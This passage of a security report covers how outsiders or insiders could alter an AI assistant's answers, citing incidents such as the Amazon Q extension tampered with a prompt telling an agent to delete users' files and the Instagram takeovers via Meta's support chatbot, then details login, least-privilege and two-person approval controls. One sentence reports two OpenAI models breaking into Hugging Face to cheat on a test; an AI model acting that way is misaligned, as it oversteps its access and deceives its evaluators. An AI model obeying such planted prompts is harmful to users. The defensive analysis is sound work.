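CodeWall's claim that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail", its most worrying for defenders, is too strong. As Kiledjian says, the trail depends on whether the operator logs changes to the database, keeps old versions of its settings and looks for anomalies. An edit made through Lilli's flaw would have left no software release to review, and probably no entry in the history of any settings page, because the attacker would not have used one. But the request would still have passed through a web server, and most web servers log requests. If auditing was switched on, the database would also have recorded the write, under the application's login. An investigator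 would then have to match the time of the write with the web logs to find its source.

Comparing the prompt with an approved copy would reveal a change even without a log, so the claim would be true only of a system with no database auditing, no version history and no approved copy. Many systems may well fit that description, but CodeWall did not show that Lilli did.

### OpenAI's code repository

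Hacktron, another security company, went further into an AI developer's systems than CodeWall did, but not as far towards users' answers. In July 2026 three of its researchers gained control of the server behind OpenAI's public help forum, and from there reached an internal OpenAI code repository. Hacktron published its account in September. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* quotes it as saying that the whole process took "less than 72 hours". (Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, dates the events to June, but the attack depended on Claude Opus 5, a model that other reports say Anthropic released on 24 July.)

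The researchers needed two flaws. The first, in software that processed images uploaded to the forum, gave them access to the forum server. The second was in OpenAI's single sign-on, the system that lets people use one login for several services. *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) explains that this flaw let the researchers into the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had signed in to the forum, including some OpenAI employees. One employee had connected Codex, OpenAI's AI tool for programmers, to the company's GitHub organisation, so whoever controlled that employee's Codex account could use the connection.

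To prove their access, the researchers used the employee's Codex account to open a harmless pull request (a proposal to change code) in the internal repository. According to Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, they chose to change a README, a file of explanatory text. They avoided looking at sensitive material and reported the flaws. OpenAI fixed its own part about 14 hours after the report and paid a $6,500 bounty.

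Reports differ on how many employees were affected. Bradbury describes access to one employee's account, while The Hacker News says the researchers took over several employees' accounts. Both could be right if the researchers opened several accounts and used only one to reach the repository.

The researchers used an employee's ChatGPT account, and there is no report that they reached the servers that run the models, changed a system prompt or altered any answer. The CBS headline could give the false impression that they had broken into ChatGPT as a service. They did not try to get their pull request accepted, and a pull request has no effect until a person or an automated process accepts it and the new code is released.

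According to 李, in *用魔法打败魔法，OpenAI被Claude“黑了*, an article on a Chinese financial news site that cites The Wall Street Journal, the researchers could read OpenAI's private software and submit changes to it. Few people would probably have listed the help forum among the systems that lead to that code. The most obvious danger was theft, since Deutscher reports, from the same newspaper, that the repository contained OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets". A malicious intruder might also have tried to alter the model's live answers. Whether a change to the code could have reached them depends on OpenAI's review and release process, which outsiders can't see.

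### Leaked keys and a build token

The oldest case in the table concerns the Rabbit r1, a device sold in 2024 that answered spoken questions. That June, a group of hobbyists and researchers called Rabbitude announced that it had seen the company's source code and found working keys written into it. The keys gave access to Rabbit's accounts with outside suppliers, including ElevenLabs, which turned the assistant's text into speech. Rabbitude said the ElevenLabs key would let its holder read every answer the devices had ever given, alter their responses and disable the devices.

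The key gave control over text replacements, a feature normally used to correct pronunciation. An attacker could have used it to swap words in the device's spoken answers after the model had produced them, so checking the model or its prompt would not have revealed the change. Rabbit said at first that it knew of no compromise of its systems or leak of customer data. It later replaced the keys and blamed an employee, since dismissed, for leaking them to the group. Nobody reported that a customer heard an altered answer.

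The closest publicly known case was a July 2025 attack on Amazon Q, Amazon's AI assistant for programmers. Amazon distributes it partly as an extension to a popular code editor, and the extension had nearly a million installations at the time. An outsider obtained a token belonging to the system that builds the extension. The token had wider permissions than it needed, and the outsider used it to add text to the extension's source code, including a prompt instructing an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon then released the altered version to its users.

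In this report's terms, an outsider had hijacked a service account and tampered with a product in use. Amazon said that an error kept the added code from running and that the attack affected no customer resources. The intruder told the news site 404 Media that the code was deliberately defective and meant as a warning. Either way, the error seems to be what protected customers, because the altered version had already passed through Amazon's release process. Amazon published a security notice on 23 July, about six days after releasing the altered version and on the same day as 404 Media's story.

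### Why an outsider's change could go unreported

In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that attackers had infected two employees' devices through a tampered software package. The Hacker News reports that they took a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories, though OpenAI said that nobody had modified its production systems. Fortune (2026) reported that two of OpenAI's own models broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face to cheat on a test. Outsiders have used hijacked staff logins to change what an ordinary online service shows the public. In July 2020 attackers tricked Twitter employees into giving up their logins, then used the company's internal tools to post a bitcoin scam from 45 accounts, including Joe Biden's.

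AI assistants are unlikely to be immune to such attacks. The lack of a confirmed case could mean that attackers have rarely tried or that successful changes don't become public, and there is some evidence for both.

Many intruders have little to gain from altering an assistant's answers, because data and credentials are easier to sell. The people Microsoft sued over stolen keys to its AI service, for example, used the keys to produce forbidden content, which did not require changing what other customers read. An intruder who wants to mislead an assistant's users needs a motive such as fraud, politics or sabotage, and risks losing access if someone notices the change.

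However, a victim may never find out. Hacktron tested the same image flaw against several other companies, including Slack and Meta, and sent thousands of malformed images that crashed the programs processing them. According to Trent, Hacktron says only Shopify noticed. A company that misses repeated crashes could easily miss a few altered sentences in a model's output.

Even if a company notices strange answers, it may mistake them for an ordinary fault. Anthropic needed weeks to trace the accidental faults of 2025 described earlier. An operator that finds a plausible bug may stop looking before it checks who last edited the prompt. Suspicion can also fall on the wrong person, because when an intruder uses an engineer's login, the settings log shows the engineer's name.

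Companies also choose not to disclose some intrusions. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI told its employees and board that April, but not the public or the FBI, on the grounds that the hacker had stolen no user or partner data. The New York Times made the breach public the following year. A company that followed the same reasoning might not disclose an altered system prompt, because changing a prompt doesn't require stealing anyone's data.

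How cases come to light also distorts the record. Grok's users exposed both unauthorised edits, once by reading the model's displayed reasoning and once because the odd replies were public. Lilli's users are McKinsey staff who see their own conversations, so a false answer there might never have reached anyone outside the firm. Much of the remaining evidence comes from security researchers who, if they behave properly, stop before harming anyone. Their work can show that access was possible but will almost never produce an altered answer for a real user.

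Two confirmed changes at a single company are too few to estimate how often insiders or outsiders alter a model's outputs. They do show that one person could change a prominent assistant's answers and that a formal review process did not prevent it. For outsiders, the best evidence is how close they have come to altering outputs. The Amazon Q attacker got altered instructions into a released product.

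Getting that close is also becoming cheaper. Hacktron's researchers first used Claude Opus 4.8 to build their attack on the forum software, but could not make it work reliably against the forum's normal defences. Trent reports that Opus 5 produced a working version in about three hours, and that the AI use for the whole campaign, covering OpenAI and the other companies, cost less than $3,000. People still chose the target, found the sign-on flaw and decided what to do with the access. But nearly all the cases in the table date from before attackers could buy such help so cheaply, so the small number of outsiders in the record is weak evidence about how many there will be.

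## Keeping attackers out of administrator accounts

An outsider who wants to change an assistant's answers needs one of the logins in the operator's inventory, or a flaw that makes a login unnecessary. Attackers can get a login by luring its owner to a fake site, copying the session after a real login, finding a key that someone left in code, or getting a help desk to reset the account. Sometimes they don't have to steal anything, because the software still has its default password or a former employee's login still works.

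### Phished passwords

Many organisations require a code sent by text message as well as a password. The code stops an attacker who has only the password, but not one who uses a fake login page to relay whatever the user types. Suppose one of Northmoor's prompt editors follows a link to a copy of the company's login page, at an address that differs from the real one by a letter. The editor types a password, and the attacker's server enters it on the real page. The real site texts the editor a code. The editor types the code into the fake page, and the attacker's server passes it on before it expires. The code contains no information about where the editor typed it, so the real site accepts it.

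A login key bound to a web address prevents this. People call such keys passkeys, or hardware security keys when the key is a separate device that plugs into a computer. They work like this:

1. When the editor registers the device with a site, the device creates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which the site stores. The device files the pair under the site's web address.
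2. At each login the site sends a new random number, called a challenge.
3. The browser passes the challenge to the device, together with the address of the page that is really open. The editor doesn't have to read or check this address.
4. The device looks for a private key filed under that address. If there is one, the editor touches the device, which signs a message containing the challenge and the address.
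5. The site uses the public key to check the signature, and also checks that the challenge and address are the right ones.

On the fake page, the browser gives the device the fake address. The device has no key filed under that address, so the login fails at the fourth step, even if the editor is completely fooled. If the attacker somehow obtained a signature, it would contain the wrong address and the real site would reject it.

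The protection covers only the login. Malware on the editor's laptop can use the account after the editor has logged in. An attacker can also send the editor to the real site, where the address is correct, and ask for approval of a malicious application. More often the weak point is a fallback login method. If the site still accepts text codes from people who have lost their device, an attacker can use a fake page to tell the editor that the security key isn't working and ask for a code instead. Some passkeys also sync between devices through a personal Apple or Google account, so their security depends partly on that account. Administrators are better off with keys that can't leave the hardware.

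Physical security keys are one of the cheaper controls. Northmoor's 35 administrator accounts belong to 31 people and four programs. Two keys per person, at roughly £30 to £50 per key, would cost £2,000 to £3,000. Setting up the keys and replacing lost ones would also take time.

### Stolen sessions

After a user logs in, the site gives the browser a session token so that the user doesn't have to log in again on every page. Anyone who copies the token is logged in as that user. Programmers' command-line tools store similar tokens, which often last much longer.

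On 21 October 2026, an attacker published a version of LiteLLM, a popular open-source model gateway, containing malware that stole users' credentials. According to Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, the attacker had first stolen a GitHub command-line token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. GitHub normally makes people repeat their second login step before a sensitive action, but not when they use this type of token, which it issues after that step. The owner's two-factor login therefore gave no protection once the attacker had the token. The attacker used it to collect the tokens of two engineers before publishing the malicious version.

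The simplest defense against stolen session tokens is to keep sessions short. If a token lasts eight hours, a copy stolen in the morning is useless by the evening. A stronger defense is to tie the session to one device. The browser creates a private key in the computer's security chip, and the site issues tokens that last only a few minutes, requiring a new signature from the chip for each one. A token copied to another computer soon expires, and the attacker can't renew it there. However, malware that stays on the original computer can still use the session. An operator may also have device-bound sessions in its browsers but not in its command-line tools.

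### Account recovery and the Instagram takeovers

Attackers can take over an account by resetting its login instead of stealing it. In spring 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts through an AI support assistant. Those accounts belonged to users, not administrators, but staff logins also need a recovery process, which can fail in the same way.

Meta's *Customer support* page advertises an assistant that can reset passwords and help people regain access. The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta's own AI chatbot* describes how an attacker asked the assistant to add a new email address to someone else's account. The assistant sent a code to the new address and offered a password reset once the attacker repeated the code back, even though this proved only that the attacker could read email sent to that address.

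The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected by a breach that began on 17 April and was discovered on 31 May. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, calls that state's count an upper bound because some of the logins may have been by the accounts' real owners, and the national total is presumably an upper bound too. The hijacked accounts included the Obama White House's old account and that of a senior US Space Force official.

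Sources disagree on whether the language model was at fault. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* treats the attack as a kind of prompt injection, a weakness of the model. In its letter, Meta blames a bug in separate code, which failed to compare the new email address with the one on file, and maintains that the assistant worked as intended. The remedy is much the same either way. Code outside the model should enforce the check, for example by sending a confirmation to the original address, and nothing a person types to the assistant should be able to disable it.

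Two-factor authentication probably protected the accounts that had it turned on, although The Decoder also reported that the attackers had bypassed it entirely. Meta explained in its letter that an attacker who had reset a password could log in only if the owner had not turned on a second factor. The hackers had no reason to protect Meta's reputation, and they too admitted that their method failed on accounts with two-factor authentication, according to Krebs on Security (2026).

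So weak recovery let an attacker bypass even the strongest password, but not a second factor, because this recovery route could reset only the password. Many workplace help desks can also remove a second factor, since employees often lose phones and security keys. A caller who persuades the help desk to do that can get past a hardware key without having the key.

Replacing the assistant with people would not be enough. The Next Web argues that a human agent would have checked the caller's identity first, but Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, points out that attackers also trick human support staff. In 2020, attackers tricked Twitter employees into giving up their logins.

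Stricter recovery makes it harder for legitimate users to get back into their accounts. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) reports that the company raised its success rate in recovering hacked accounts in the United States and Canada by more than 30%, in relative terms, that year. A service with billions of users can't ask each of them to visit an office. Northmoor has only 31 people to cover, so it can require a colleague who knows the person to confirm a reset face to face or by video. It can also notify the old contact details and wait a few hours before restoring powerful permissions. A second registered key in a locked drawer would make most resets unnecessary.

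### Keys that belong to software

A release pipeline can't touch a physical security key, so programs usually log in with a stored key, a long string of characters that anyone who copies it can generally use from anywhere. The 2026 attack on LiteLLM began with a stored key. On 27 May, an employee accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. The company noticed quickly, removed the file and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. An attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days after it was published. The system stored the owner's GitHub token because the agents needed a way to propose code changes, and someone had given them a personal token with full rights instead of a limited service account.

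Zeabur, a small company that hosts applications, had a similar problem. In October 2026, attackers used its leaked internal credentials to read stored settings, which often include passwords and keys, from 321,810 accounts. Lojo (2026) gives the same figure in *Zeabur Breach Exposes 321,810 Accounts*. According to Heaton (2026), in *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys*, Zeabur's administrator tokens never expired and had not changed since January 2024. The company had replaced its credentials after another breach in August but missed these tokens. Zeabur plans to close by the end of the year. Heaton also describes how a thief stole a service account's credentials at PingCAP, which runs a cloud database, and copied internal data for four weeks.

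Some keys are hard to recognize, and few inventories would include one that is part of an email address. GitLab, a site for storing and releasing code, gives each user a private email address for filing reports. The Hacker News' *A Leaked GitLab Issue Email Address Lets Anyone Push Code* (2026) warns that the token in this address never expires and can let whoever has it change code with that user's permissions.

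The best replacement for a stored key is a credential that expires within minutes or hours. When a release job starts, the system running it issues a signed statement identifying the job, and the cloud provider exchanges that statement for a temporary credential. If someone accidentally publishes the credential, it will probably expire before anybody finds it. If LiteLLM's master key had expired after 24 hours, it would have worked for only the first of those 136 days.

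However, short-lived credentials don't help much while the attacker is still on the machine that receives them. In October 2026 an attacker broke out of the isolated space where Railway, another hosting company, builds its customers' software, and read a credential from the build server. According to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), this credential was supposed to authorise only build work, such as storing finished programs. But the internal system that schedules builds accepted it too, and the attacker used that system to read other builds' secrets. The credential also gave access to a copy of Railway's own source code, which helped the attacker find further ways in.

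Railway revoked the credential ten hours after the break-in began but needed another 16 hours to get the attacker out. By then the attacker had decrypted secrets from up to 100,000 customer workspaces. A credential that expired every hour might have changed little, since the attacker could have read its replacement from the same server. The scheduling system lacked a check that the credential was meant for it.

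If five programs share a key, engineers can't tell from the log which one made a change, and they put off replacing the key for fear of breaking one of the programs. Each program should therefore have its own key.

A gateway's master key needs the most care because it usually controls routing, filters and everyone else's keys. LiteLLM's *Security Best Practices* recommends keeping it in a secret store, outside code and configuration files, and following a procedure for changing it. The page also warns against changing a related secret, the salt key, once the gateway has stored credentials. Operators should know before an emergency which secrets they can't easily replace.

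An operator's security also depends on its suppliers' service accounts. In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP hijacked the service account of Trivy, a widely used security scanner, and released a malicious version of it, according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*. Five days later two malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* traces them to the compromised scanner and says they were available for about 40 minutes.

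Investigators concluded that the intruders in both the Railway and October LiteLLM attacks mainly wanted keys to AI services, which they could use or sell. No one has reported that the intruders changed any assistant's answers, but their access could have let them do so.

### Default passwords and former staff

Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*, reports that the security company Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways reachable from the internet. About 295, or 9.6%, either accepted the master key from the product's documentation or had no login. When an operator set up no login, the software treated every visitor as an administrator, a default that LiteLLM has since changed. Administrators can add custom filters written in code, so a visitor to one of these gateways could have rewritten answers as well as run up bills. The scan did not cover gateways on private networks, which may be better or worse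 configured but are reachable by fewer people.

The most reliable fix for default keys is software that won't start until the operator sets a new key. Otherwise, the operator has to look for default keys itself, including on test systems, which may hold real provider keys.

If a login still works after an employee leaves, the former employee, or anyone who has the password, can still use it. The US prosecution of Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, discussed under criminal liability, concerns access that continued after an employer dismissed them. The usual control is a single staff directory. When Northmoor removes someone from the directory, every connected system should remove that person's access, and LiteLLM can delete their keys.

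Revoking a leaver's access works only for keys that the system has recorded under that person's name. Someone who knows the shared master key will still know it after leaving, and a local account created during an outage may not be connected to the directory. Supplier staff are harder still, since Northmoor won't necessarily hear when one of them changes jobs. If software uses an engineer's personal token and removing the engineer would break the release pipeline, colleagues may leave the account active for months, so programs should have their own accounts from the beginning.

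### Routes that need no login

None of the controls above help if an attacker can reach the serving software directly and use it without logging in. Some serving software, such as Ollama, a popular program for running open models, has no built-in login by design. Ollama's interface for querying models can also create and delete them. By default, it accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 Ollama hosts on the public internet over 293 days of scanning. Many were probably home computers, so the figure is a poor guide to how businesses run their assistants.

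Ray, which Northmoor uses to train its adapter, has a longer history of exposure. Its developers intend clusters to run on trusted networks, and they disputed a 2023 report that treated the lack of a login as a flaw. In November 2025 the security company Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet and described a campaign in which attackers exploited the missing login to mine cryptocurrency on such servers. An operator that checked only for missing patches would not have found this problem, because there was no patch.

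Attackers can also get in through mistakes in the code. In August 2025 NVIDIA fixed several flaws in its inference server, Triton. Wiz, which discovered them, warned that an attacker without a login could combine them to take over the server, steal models and alter their answers. An April 2025 flaw in vLLM, another inference server, had the highest possible severity score but affected only installations with an optional component called Mooncake. To tell whether such a warning applies, an operator needs an inventory of components as well as products.

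The time available to install a fix has shrunk. At the end of March 2025, Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, fixed a flaw that let strangers run code on its servers, and CISA listed it as exploited five weeks later. When Langflow disclosed another serious flaw in March 2026, the security company Sysdig saw attacks within about 20 hours. Attackers exploited a flaw in how LiteLLM checked keys within 36 hours of its disclosure. SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug* quotes Michael Clark of Sysdig, who puts the average time from disclosure to exploitation in 2025 at 23 days and attributes the change to AI. The comparison is loose because the 23 days is an average over many products, while the individual cases made the news for their speed.

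The 36 hours also began after the fix was released. Dholakia and Jaffer explain in *Security Update* that LiteLLM fixed the flaw in a stable release and published its advisory afterwards. Operators who already had that release were safe when the attacks began. But attackers can study a fix before there is any advisory. LiteLLM (2026) argues that AI agents can use a public patch to work out an attack before users upgrade, and in October it announced a private registry that gives early access to fixes for its most serious flaws.

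Keeping up with security fixes is a lot of work. *August Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaffer) reports that LiteLLM released 79 in one month, 25 of them to access control. In October, *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026) reported further serious flaws. Official lists of exploited flaws help an operator decide what to fix first, but they are incomplete. CISA's list includes the login flaw that Wiz found on hundreds of public gateways. However, *3 flaws exploited* (Torres, 2026) notes that on 26 November the research company VulnCheck listed as exploited other LiteLLM flaws that were not on CISA's list.

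Installing every new version immediately is also risky. LiteLLM's malicious October release was available from the main download site for Python software for about two hours, and systems that updated automatically were the most likely to install it. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the malicious version was downloaded about 49,000 times in total, and that within four and a half hours of its release the attacker was testing stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models they could reach.

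Operators can put management interfaces on a private network, where staff need a separate login before they can load the page. A newly disclosed flaw in those interfaces is then much less urgent because strangers can't reach it. The operator can wait a few days before installing most releases, while fixing actively exploited flaws immediately. A private network doesn't stop an attacker who already controls a laptop inside it, and the public side of the gateway, which has to accept users' questions, still needs fast patching.

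### What each control costs and how to check it

A written policy is weak evidence that these controls are in place. LiteLLM's staff knew in May that they had to revoke the exposed keys, so their written procedure would have looked sound. A list of working keys with their creation dates would have shown that the master key was still active. An assessor should ask for exports from live systems and test results, starting with the accounts that can reach the most change points.

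| Control | Main cost | Usual exception | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware-bound login keys | Two keys per person, and support for lost ones | Text codes remain as a fallback | Export of every login method registered for each administrator |
| Short sessions tied to a device | More frequent logins, and some incompatible tools | Command-line tokens | Failed attempt to use a copied test token on another computer |
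| Strict account recovery | A locked-out engineer may lose half a day | An urgent call from someone senior | Records of the last ten resets, and a test call to the help desk |
| Expiring credentials for software | Engineers' time to rebuild pipelines | An old system that accepts only fixed keys | List of all keys with creation date, expiry date and last use |
| One limited key per program | More keys to manage | A master key kept for convenience | Test showing that unrelated systems reject the key |
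| No default passwords | Very little | Test and demonstration systems | Scan of all systems, including test ones, for default logins |
| Prompt removal of leavers | Connecting every system to the staff directory | Shared keys, local accounts and supplier staff | Personnel department's leaving dates compared with account closure times |
| Private management interfaces | Setting up and supporting remote access | A temporary opening for a supplier that nobody closes | Scan from outside the organisation's network |
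| Fast patching | Evening and weekend work, and occasional outages | Optional components and forgotten copies | Installed versions and dates compared with published advisories |

Northmoor should first scan its network from outside and list its keys, since it could do both within a day or two without buying anything. Rebuilding the release pipeline to use temporary credentials might take weeks. In the meantime, the team can replace the old keys by hand and restrict where each one works.

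## Preventing one account from changing the system alone

Even an operator with good login controls should assume that an attacker will eventually take over one of its administrator accounts, and an insider already has one. The operator can limit the damage by giving each account less power and by requiring a second person for the most dangerous changes.

### Less power, for less time

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. In *Design for Least Privilege*, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues at Google apply it to administrators' tools as well as to administrators themselves. Suppose Northmoor's release pipeline updates a settings file by logging in to each server with full administrator access. The pipeline can then also read data or replace programs, and so can anyone who steals its login. A narrower tool would only accept a new settings file, check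 it and restart the server. A thief could still send a bad file but could do nothing else with that login, and the log would record which file arrived.

Northmoor can remove a lot of access without stopping anyone's work. Its four analysts need reports but don't need write access to model files. Its eight senior claims handlers can send new documents to the team that maintains the collection, and its seven developers can work on a test copy. These changes would cut the number of logins that can alter answers from 35 to 16, and the number that can alter the system prompt from 17 to 10.

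If the operator cuts permissions too far, people will work around the limits, as GOV.UK's developers did by using a more powerful role by default. Barrett and colleagues warn that engineers without a good test system will test on the live one.

The operator can use temporary elevation for powers that people need only occasionally. Engineers work with an ordinary account and request the stronger role when they need it, and the system removes the role after a few hours. GOV.UK's full administrator role works this way for most engineers. If each of Northmoor's platform engineers and cloud owners needed full rights for ten hours a month, a login stolen at a random moment would have about a 1.4% chance of carrying those rights. But the thief can also request the stronger role, so a colleague should have to approve each request.

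The operator can also use the requests to identify recurring tasks and build a limited tool for each. *Privilege Escalation in Cloud-Native App Production Environments*, from Cloud Native Now, describes one that lets on-call engineers reboot a system without special permissions.

### The two-person rule

Under the two-person rule, the system blocks each change until a second person approves it. The US standards institute NIST calls this dual authorisation. Under NIST's text, reproduced in *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, both people must have the skill to judge whether a change is correct, and both are accountable for it. For example, a platform engineer at an insurer could confirm that a prompt file will load, but might not know that a new sentence about storm damage to fences is false. The person approving a prompt therefore needs to know the insurance policies.

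Two people can collude, and NIST suggests rotating the people who hold this duty to make collusion harder. A related NIST control, quoted in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, bars people who administer access from also administering the audit records. Otherwise, someone could grant themselves a permission, use it and delete the evidence.

Many organisations have a written policy that a colleague must review each change. An intruder has no reason to follow it, and somebody bypassed such a review at xAI in May 2025. If the live system enforces the rule, it rejects an unapproved change no matter who sends it.

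Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes how the company enforces such a rule on Borg, the system that runs its internal programs. Before starting a program, Borg checks that it meets its service's policy, which by default requires the code and settings to have gone through Google's review process. If the program fails the check, Borg doesn't start it or issue the credential it would use to prove its identity to other services, even when the person making the request has permission to deploy software.

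Google allows looser rules for services that handle no sensitive data. Some machine-learning code changes too often for a person to review each version before deployment, so Google uses other controls that it does not describe. When a company says it enforces review, customers should therefore ask whether the rule covers the team that runs the model.

An assessor can test in a few minutes whether the system enforces review. Someone with full release rights tries to release a harmless, unapproved change to a test system with the same rules as the live one. If the change goes through, policy requires review but the system doesn't enforce it.

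### Changing one sentence in a system prompt

After a storm, one of Northmoor's prompt editors wants the assistant to tell policyholders to photograph damage before clearing it up. With an enforced two-person rule, the change would go like this:

1. The editor writes the sentence in a repository that keeps every version and shows the old and new text side by side. The editor's login cannot write to the live system.
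2. Software puts a few hundred standard questions to a test copy of the assistant that uses the new prompt.
3. A second editor reads the change and the test results, then approves that exact text. The system identifies the text by its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. If the author edits the sentence after approval, the approval lapses.
4. A signing service confirms that the author and the approver are different people and signs the fingerprint. Neither editor can read the signing key, and nor can the release pipeline.
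5. The pipeline sends the prompt to one server that handles about 2% of conversations. The server checks the signature before loading the text.
6. For an hour, monitoring software compares this server's errors, blocked answers and complaints with those of the other servers. If nothing looks wrong, the pipeline extends the change to 20% of conversations and then to all of them.
7. If one of these measures crosses a set limit, the pipeline restores the previous signed prompt without waiting for a person.

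Barrett and colleagues recommend keeping signing separate from the automated pipeline that delivers the file. An intruder who takes over the pipeline can still deliver an altered prompt, but the servers will not load it. The signing service becomes the more attractive target, so it should do nothing but sign and have very few administrators.

Automatic rollback works best against mistakes that break something. A fluent false sentence about one rare type of claim would probably pass the tests and the hour of monitoring, so the second editor's review is the main defence against deliberate tampering. An intruder could also use unrestricted rollback to restore an old prompt with a known fault, because its signature would still be valid. The pipeline should therefore restore only the last good version automatically, and a second person should approve anything older.

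Output filters, sampling settings and routing rules can go through the same approval process because a person can read them. Whoever approves a new adapter can't evaluate its weights by reading them, so they have to check where the file came from, who trained it and how it performed in tests. Requiring approval for every edited document in the retrieval store might cause long delays, so Northmoor could require it only for pages that state what a policy covers or where to send money.

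### Ways round the approval

Many assistants probably keep their system prompts in a database, as Lilli did. An approval step on the settings page doesn't stop someone who writes to the database directly, but the change has no effect if the server rejects unsigned prompts. The application's database login should also have read-only access to prompts. A platform engineer with full rights could still replace the program that checks the signature, which is one reason to make those rights temporary and to check what software is actually running.

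An approver who can edit the approval rules can turn them off. Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval*, the manual for a feature of a commercial data platform, requires every approval policy to include a rule that changes to its approvers or settings need approval too. The rule also covers the single sign-on settings, since someone who controls those could log in as an approver. Another rule can require approval before anyone resets a password or turns off multi-factor authentication. Without such rules, one of Northmoor's cloud owners could create a second account and approve their own changes with it.

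Emergency accounts skip approval by design. Barrett and colleagues warn that using these accounts can become routine if nobody reviews it, which makes the two-person rule voluntary.

Engineers now use AI agents to write and release changes, often with the engineer's own permissions. If the agent proposes a change and the engineer approves it, the log shows two parties, but anyone who steals the engineer's login controls both. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that AI models used inside a company amplify insider threats, partly because they are powerful tools for causing damage. The approval system should treat an agent and the person directing it as one party and require a different person to approve the agent's changes. An AI can also review changes, as long as its approval does not replace a person's.

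Approvers sometimes give in to pressure. Barrett and colleagues point out that an engineer may not feel able to reject a suspicious request from a manager, or from someone standing over their desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a share of approvals. They also advise making sure, before building an approval system, that people can refuse requests in practice, because otherwise the system has little value.

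### The takeover arithmetic

Suppose an operator has 40 administrator accounts, and attackers have a 1% chance of taking over each one in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that none is taken over is 0.99^40, or 66.9%, so the chance of at least one takeover is 33.1%. With 5 accounts, that chance is 4.9%. By the same formula, Northmoor's cut from 35 accounts to 16 would lower its risk from 29.7% to 14.9%.

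If a change needs two accounts, the attackers must take over at least two. For n accounts, each with a yearly chance p, the probability is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The last term removes the years in which exactly one account falls. The result is 6.1% for 40 accounts and 0.1% for 5.

These figures assume that the accounts have nothing in common, but staff usually log in through one shared provider. If attackers compromise the provider, they can log in as both the author and the approver. Giving the provider its own 1% yearly chance of compromise changes the results as follows:

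| Accounts | One is enough | Two needed | One is enough, shared provider | Two needed, shared provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 33.1% | 6.1% | 33.8% | 7.0% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.1% | 5.9% | 1.1% |

The provider keeps the risk from falling below about 1%. An operator with five accounts and a two-person rule gains almost nothing by removing another account, because about nine-tenths of its remaining risk comes from the provider. Having approvers confirm each change with a hardware key registered directly with the signing service would help more, because a false login from the provider would no longer be enough to approve a change.

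In a large organisation, the author and approver of a change often use the same kind of centrally managed computer, so an attacker who can break into one may be able to break into the others. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the person making a risky change also confirm it on a specially secured phone. This protects against an attacker who has compromised many computers but not against an insider, who would confirm the change, so they combine it with approval by a second person.

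The 1% figure is only an illustration, and real takeovers are not independent, since one phishing campaign may reach every administrator. On the other hand, two takeovers in the same year may be months apart, and the operator may have recovered the first account before the second is hijacked.

The calculation also leaves out careless approval. In 4.8% of years, attackers take over exactly one of the five accounts. Suppose they use it to propose a malicious change, and honest colleagues approve one such change in ten. This adds about 0.5 percentage points to the yearly risk, roughly five times the risk from two separate takeovers. In that case, careless review should concern the operator more than the number of accounts.

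### Urgent fixes and small teams

Getting a second person's approval takes little time during normal working hours. If Northmoor changes its prompt five times a week and each review takes 15 minutes, reviews take 75 minutes a week. Getting that approval is harder when the assistant starts giving dangerous advice in the middle of the night and only one engineer is awake.

Many urgent fixes do not need new prompt text, so Northmoor can let one person switch the assistant off or restore the last approved prompt. An intruder could misuse these powers, but the resulting outage or slightly outdated answers would be easier to notice and reverse than a false sentence in the prompt. Adding new text should still require a second person, who can come from the on-call rota. There is little reason to relax this rule at night, when somebody made the May 2025 edit to Grok's prompt.

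Operators keep "breakglass" access, which bypasses the normal checks, in case the approval system fails. At Google, a developer who overrides the deployment check has to give a reason. The system logs it with a reference to a snapshot of the code, and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. A separate check runs at least once a day to look for programs started this way.

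Barrett and colleagues advise limiting breakglass access to a small group and testing it regularly. In their example, a team reviews the past week's uses at its weekly meeting. Team members know the work, so they can notice when someone keeps opening a resource their job does not require.

However, a record that someone opened an unrestricted session reveals little about what they did in it, and a knowledgeable insider can get around many tools that record commands. After an emergency, Northmoor should reload its prompts, filters and routing rules from approved copies instead of relying on the log to show every change. NIST also advises weighing the risk of a two-person rule where public safety depends on an immediate response, according to G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*. The risk could matter for an assistant used by ambulance dispatchers, but rarely for one that answers insurance questions.

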